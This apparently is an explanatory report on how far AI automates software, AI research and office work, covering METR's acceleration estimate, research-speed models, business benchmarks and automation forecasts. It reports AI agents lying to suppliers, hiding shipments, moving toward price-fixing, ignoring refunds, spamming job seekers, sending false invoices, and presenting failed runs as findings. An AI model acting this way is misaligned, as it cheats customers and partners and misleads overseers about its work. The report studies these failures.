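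A mistake in serving code can also do more harm than a misread chart, which a researcher can check again. It can interrupt the service for millions of users, so an engineer is more likely to step in before the agent has finished. The code also has to fit a large existing system and cope with rare combinations of heavy traffic and failing hardware, as a driverless car has to cope with rare events on the road. Because specialists have already spent years making this code fast, the remaining improvements may be the difficult ones.

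In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. The summary of Udinmwen's article is too strong when it says that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference tasks, because an agent that needed help may still have finished the task.

Measurability better explains which work researchers delegate at all. They hand over coding and monitoring, which give quick results, but keep most decisions about what to study, whose results take longer to appear. METR's finding that agents are weaker on tasks requiring judgment fits this pattern. But researchers may also keep those decisions because they enjoy making them or because OpenAI holds them responsible, so the pattern doesn't prove that agents would decide badly.

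### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It is hard to tell from task success rates whether AI research as a whole has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models.

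METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

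Other choices in the analysis moved the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster pace of AI development. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

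Outsiders can't check that 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and even those who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. METR's conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's own because METR is independent, but it is still a judgment.

Anthropic's own figures were only slightly lower. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the gain from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic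 risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

All these estimates rely mainly on tasks with clear answers. The doubling is therefore good evidence that models are improving more quickly at checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

### Why faster tasks don't give equally faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for an experiment, waits three days while it runs, and spends a day analysing the results. If agents did all the coding and analysis instantly, the cycle would shrink from six days to three, which would only double the number of experiments. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but each would need its own chips.

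Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to ask how much faster researchers must have become. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) AI progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each brings a threefold gain a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which previously would have taken three years.

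Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, so discovery also depends on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which both count equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the rate of discovery with the same computing power, labour has to become nine times as productive. The next table shows the increase in labour productivity needed for other overall speed-ups, again assuming that computing power and algorithms contributed equally in the past.

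| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.8 times as fast | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

The second row shows roughly what a doubling would require if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Cotra allows for these uncertainties and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

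A tenfold speed-up in this sense would achieve more than hiring ten times as many staff, because the larger staff would spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra compares the speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that labour can fairly easily replace computing power. In the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software production, labour and code are much poorer substitutes for each other. If labour and computing power were equally poor substitutes in AI research, even unlimited labour would speed up discovery by only 26%, and AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress. So if METR's estimate is right, researchers must have found ways to get more from each chip. One way would be to use agents to catch broken training runs overnight, which would save hours of computing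 power.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is scarce. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments to run.

The same caution applies to counts of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) accepts that this does not amount to eight times as much research, but argues that coding agents alone must have at least doubled researchers' output.

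Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and each hour of other work can use only a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would double their output and the amount of code they could use. Researchers actually merged eight times as much code, which suggests that the limit is less strict. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than releases. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the conclusion.

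A reader commenting on Kwa's note described a different limit. Their team can now test more product ideas, and do it faster, but it finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research is like this, faster experiments will help less than better judgment about which experiments to run. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

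The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows how much longer it can take to judge an idea's value than to test it on a benchmark. In 2017 its inventors at Google trained their best version in three and a half days, and its translation scores immediately showed that it beat earlier systems. More than five years passed, and developers built much larger models, before ChatGPT made clear how valuable the idea was.

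## Business operations and office work

A company usually finds out sooner than a research laboratory whether it is succeeding, because its accounts show a profit or loss every month. If AI takes over work that is easy to check first, it should learn to run a business fairly early. So far, though, it has done much better at individual office tasks than at running a whole business.

### Six kinds of office work

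The table gives rough ratings for late 2026.

| Work | Can AI do it? | Time to check the result | Can people state the goal fully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry and claims processing | Usually, in standard cases | Seconds for an entry, months for a disputed claim | Mostly |
| Customer service | For common questions | Minutes to weeks | Partly |
| Bookkeeping | Mostly, with review | Days, but years for some tax errors | Mostly |
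| Sales | In part, such as drafting quotes | Weeks to months | Partly |
| Project management | In part, such as tracking progress | Months | Poorly |
| Running a company | Not yet without help | Years | Hardly |

Even for the tasks at the top of the table, the checks miss many errors. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will probably complain, but a customer whose claim is wrongly paid has no reason to. A system that learned only from complaints would learn to pay claims it should refuse. Bookkeepers enter each transaction in two accounts so that the totals have to match, but the totals still match when someone records a $1,200 laptop as a repair.

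A customer service conversation can end because the customer got an answer or gave up. The early 2025 Second Thoughts essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that a support specialist at a software company must also keep learning about new features and faults, and know when to ask a colleague for help.

Sales are easy to count, but a salesperson can close one by promising a feature that doesn't exist. AI agents can already negotiate very small deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for people, and one offered $3 for 19 ping pong balls. A clinic has much more to check before it signs a three-year software contract.

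Project management is hard to measure because a manager can meet a deadline by dropping half the features, and nobody sees how the project would have gone under someone else. The ORGWorld benchmark tests part of this work by giving models simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

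### Why profit is a poor training score

Profit is hard to use as a score for training an AI to run a company, even though accountants can calculate it to the cent and owners care about it. Reinforcement learning depends on identifying which of an agent's actions to make more likely, but a year's profit is a single number for thousands of decisions. If the agent finds a good supplier in March and sets a bad price in June, both decisions get the same credit.

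Profit also varies for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as the weather, the economy and luck. Suppose two versions of an agent run similar shops, and the better one earns $100 a month more on average. If each shop's monthly profit typically varies by $1,000 for these other reasons, a developer would need about 770 months of results from each version, or 64 years with one shop each, before a gap of that size was statistically significant at the 95% level. The developer could instead run 770 pairs of shops for one month, but the agent might then learn only what sells in that month, such as Christmas decorations in December.

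The measure also leaves out duties such as honesty and obeying the law. Suppose a customer is owed a $20 refund. If the shop ignores the request, there is a one in ten chance that the customer's bank will take the $20 back and charge a $35 fee. Ignoring the request costs $5.50 on average and paying it costs $20, so the shop makes more profit by ignoring it. The shop may lose the customer, but probably after the month's accounts have closed. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result, rewarding profit alone draws effort away from duties that profit doesn't measure.

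### A simulated vending machine

A simulation removes much of the delay. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves in business, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay for more than ten days in a row.

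The instructions say that the final bank balance is the only thing that counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages from September:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of a strong human's estimated $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
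| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The middle of the ranking is uncertain. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's result a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is wide enough to include the results of the next two models. But Fable 5.1 made only about a third as much as Astra, although the two were close on Epoch AI's general index of ability in October. Skill at this kind of business therefore seems to depend on more than general ability.

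All of these models still make far less than a good human operator might. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having people play the game.

A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting those fees shrinks Astra's lead from about $1,090 to $380. Training would be expensive even at Sol's price, because 80,000 attempts at $104 each would cost more than $8 million.

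Several models made money partly by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The competitor matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for.

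In another version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law but later moved towards fixing prices. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

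Dishonesty wasn't necessary for success. Astra never lied and made the most money, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still beat Opus 5. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Training on profit would reinforce lies whenever they raised profit, even if honest strategies could earn as much. A developer could subtract points for each lie, which is practical in a simulation that records every price and email, but in a real company some of the facts needed to catch a lie exist only in people's memories.

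### Shops with real customers

Dealing with real customers has exposed weaknesses in AI models. *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Staff persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

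The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models ran the shop and its branches in New York and London, and that weeks with a loss became rare. The models could now see what each item had cost, search for suppliers with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the model to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and more realistic promises.

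Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency toward customers as it refused. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People still had to stock the shelves, and the model could not make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

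The staff were trying to trick the shop, which made them harder customers than most. Wall Street Journal reporters were harder still, and manipulated a machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article describes a larger shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs had AI run. In September it had no customers and was losing money fast.

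Andon Labs also gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, which is too short to tell whether customers came because it was well managed or because they were curious about a café run by AI.

Agents with few rules have done harm. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the models earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Most of the models were inactive more than half the time. The experiment cost Bottleneck Labs nearly $3,200, mostly for running the models.

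Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December, is the newest test. Its stricter rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
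|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little on advertising and selling nothing. It took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15, so if a developer had used these profits as a training score, the agent would have learned to do nothing.

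Fable was better at finding customers. Its two highest-revenue businesses were a service that wrote energy reports for builders and one that printed funeral programmes. The funeral business brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any other in the test. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its five businesses would have brought in roughly $940 more. That would have nearly covered their combined loss of $1,013 if the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver. These losses exclude the cost of running the models, and three days is too short for most new businesses to make a profit.

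### Tests on paid work

Other tests measure whether AI can do a single piece of work as well as a paid professional.

| Test | Work | Average time for a person | How people grade it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | Is it at least as good as the freelancer's? | 2.5% in October 2025, 4% in February 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Is it better than the expert's, worse or a tie? | 74% wins and ties in February 2026 |
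| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI | Not given | How many of the staff's criteria does it meet? | 65% in October 2026 |

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as a set of animations for a pair of earbuds. When it launched, the best agent succeeded on about six of them. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, reported that those projects had earned freelancers $1,720 of the $143,991 total. They had paid less than half the average per project, so the agent had succeeded mainly on smaller jobs.

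The best score rose to 4% by February 2026, though part of that small rise may come from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that agents in the first tests had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The testers had eased both limits before Opus 4.5 scored 4%, so most projects were too hard for it even with more time and software. Much stronger models have come out since February, so that score probably understates what AI can do now.

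The index provides little evidence about clerical work, because its projects were chosen so that graders could judge them by looking or listening. Most involve design, video or music. Clients also could not answer questions or ask for changes, as they normally would in freelance work.

OpenAI's GDPval tests tasks closer to office work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, writing a report on an insurance claim, and answering a question about a government savings plan. In February, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%. A client who always chose the model would have got the worse version about a quarter of the time. The score doesn't show how much worse, since a quote with an ugly table and a quote with the wrong price each count as one loss. Earlier models lost mostly because they formatted the result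 badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

GDPval also gives the model exactly the information it needs. For the insurance report, it supplies the two investigators' findings. A real supervisor might have to find them among hundreds of files and call an investigator about a missing date. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test for bankers, consultants and lawyers that mixes the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. Its tasks take people only two hours, but the best score in February was 30%. The irrelevant documents may be part of the reason, although its makers also revised the tasks to be hard for AI and graded them differently.

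Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task, without help.

The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model can therefore average 65% and still make a mistake that makes a whole result useless.

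A high average score can also overstate how close a task is to automation. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, it has only a 54% chance of meeting them all. The freelance platform Upwork accounted for this when it tested agents on 322 jobs. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, experts marked some criteria as critical, and a job that failed any of them could not count as complete.

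Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow the same pattern, with little economic effect until a model is good enough and a larger effect soon after. Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't show how common this pattern will be, and a firm with lower standards would hand work over to AI sooner.

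### Why clerks have not clearly gone before programmers

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rank data entry keyers and payroll clerks as the occupations best suited to reinforcement learning. Yet the clearest cases of AI taking over most of a task come from programming. This comparison is uncertain because clerical work has no public record like GitHub's, but several obstacles affect clerks much more than programmers.

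Ordinary software had also taken over some of the easiest clerical work before language models arrived. It has handled invoices on fixed electronic forms for decades, so the clerks who remain spend more of their time on other work. Suppose 95 of every 100 insurance claims are standard and take two minutes each, while the other five are exceptions that take 40 minutes each. The standard claims take 190 minutes in total and the exceptions take 200. A system that handled every standard claim perfectly would save less than half the clerk's time, and somebody would still have to recognise the exceptions.

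The information a clerk needs is often scattered, whereas a programmer's files are mostly in one repository. An invoice, for example, may depend on an order in one system, a delivery note in another and a discount that a salesperson agreed by email. Until recently, AI also had difficulty moving between systems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February test in which a researcher asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. Another copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

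At that time, time horizons for work on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, so a five-hour horizon would shrink to three to eight minutes, but they were growing about as fast. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to finish a long strategy game, played by clicking on the screen, to winning more than 90% of the time at its basic difficulty. Difficulty using a screen is therefore probably a shrinking obstacle, though getting better at it won't help an agent find a discount that nobody wrote down.

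Access is also harder to grant than in software development. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program, and a developer can discard the result, but an agent that pays invoices needs access to the firm's real bank account, where a mistake may be hard to reverse. To prevent theft, many firms don't let one employee both enter an invoice and approve its payment, and they have at least as much reason to apply that rule to AI. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may also have to answer to a court or a regulator. These problems give firms reason to keep a person in the process even when the system makes few mistakes.

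These duties are hard to separate from the rest of the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together". The article's main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is ageing. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports. A clerk who matches invoices knows which supplier to ring when the numbers don't match. In Demirer and colleagues' model of chained tasks, manual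 steps like these raise the cost of checking because they break up the steps AI could do in a row.

Developers also have a financial reason to start elsewhere. Epoch AI compares about 1.7 million US software jobs, with median pay of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. Clerks are numerous, but they also earn much less than programmers, and they use thousands of different combinations of software, which makes it harder to sell one system to all their employers.

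Employers also have less reason to buy such a system where wages are low. Suppose a customer service chatbot costs 50 cents per call and passes a quarter of calls to a person. In a country where a person costs $4 per call, the chatbot lowers the average cost to $1.50, saving $2.50. Where a person costs $1, the average falls to 75 cents, and the saving of 25 cents may not justify installing the system.

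Expected revenue also influences which fields some researchers measure. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from fields where it earns a high return. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Price may not remain an obstacle, since GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as Astra on the vending machine test at about an eighth of the price.

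These explanations lead to different predictions. If scattered records are the main obstacle, firms that keep their orders, deliveries and payments in one system should automate their clerks' work first, whatever country they are in. If wages matter more, firms in rich countries should automate first. If liability holds firms back, insurers will keep people reviewing refused claims long after they stop checking the small claims they pay.

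## When each kind of work is expected to be automated

For years, people have predicted when software, research and office work would be automated, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Two forecasts about the same work can refer to different events. One may be about how much code AI writes, and another about whether a company could manage without its engineers.

The forecasters in the table range from company heads to survey respondents. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote it with others, and the group revises its dates every few months. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. MIT FutureTech ran the study by Mertens and colleagues, in which workers rated AI's output. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast about AI,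 and Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

| Work | Who and when | Date given | What would count | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Amodei, March 2025 | Within three to six months | AI writes 90% of code | Missed, though one company got there in April |
| Software | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Early 2027 | AI does all the coding | Not yet due |
| Software | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Not yet due |
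| AI research | Altman, October 2025 | September 2026 | A "research intern" does well-defined tasks under direction | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| AI research | Altman, October 2025 | March 2028 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | Not yet due |
| AI research | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Not yet due |
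| Text-based tasks | MIT FutureTech, 2026 | 2029 | AI succeeds at 80% to 95% of them | Over 70% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Expert work | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Not yet due |
| All work | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 | Full automation | Not yet due |
| All tasks | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Not yet due |
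| All occupations | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2116 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Not yet due |

### Software

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the 90% forecast as missed. The forecast was also vague, because Amodei didn't say whether he meant Anthropic, large software companies or everyone. At the company studied by He and colleagues, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, 13 months after Amodei's forecast. That company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most others have probably taken longer.

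In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people, during 2027. Few of its authors thought this would probably happen so soon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s. The two measures often differ. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 30% chance, 2028 a 25% chance and each later year less, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2028.

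Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario puts full coding automation 21 months after its publication and superintelligence 32 months after. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and 49 months, which puts the two milestones in late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which moves the dates to August 2027 and late 2028.

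*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", the milestone in the table's third row, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He now required AI to finish tasks that take a human one year, rather than three, 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

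Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so that a speed-up of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. The speed-up is closer to what they want to predict, but good estimates of it are also scarce. Their August forecasts gave slightly earlier dates than their April ones.

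### AI research

Altman announced OpenAI's two research goals on a livestream in October 2025. He called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

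Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate. Udinmwen reported that in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so an "intern" in this sense still fails or needs help on many such tasks. The goal for 2028 is a system that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could also meet that goal without automating research in the strict sense.

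The AI Futures Project made its largest revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

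The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extrapolated several trends, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

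The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that gain, it would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which would have been much less surprising.

Other people close to the work also think the milestone could be near. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Like the AI Futures Project's dates, his forecast applies only if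 there is no slowdown, and he is calling for a pause.

### Work in general

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines could do all human work. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

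These answers contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both groups were told to consider only what machines could do. The respondents asked about occupations may have pictured a surgeon's or a judge's whole job, including parts that are easy to overlook when thinking about tasks. A year earlier, the answers to the same questions were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The survey is good evidence that researchers expected full automation to be possible eventually, but weak evidence of when.

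In an early version of their study, Mertens and colleagues used measurements to project that AI would reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, at a quality workers would consider just good enough. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, which raised the odds of success from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1. If the odds kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 10:1 by the end of 2029, a success rate of 91%.

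The study's title contrasts crashing waves, in which AI suddenly masters a small group of tasks, with rising tides, in which it gradually improves at many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues found mostly rising tides. If that continues, AI will become able to do many kinds of office work at about the same time, and the order in which firms automate them will depend more on costs, access and liability.

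Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in the autumn, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast is about future models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and he has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

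Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). But by next year he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Whether AI research or ordinary work comes first

Much of the difference between the 2030 and 2040 forecasts comes from a disagreement about which work AI will automate first. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel expect AI to automate AI research first and then speed up everything else. Erdil and the economist Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that automating ordinary work across the economy matters more and doesn't have to wait for automated research.

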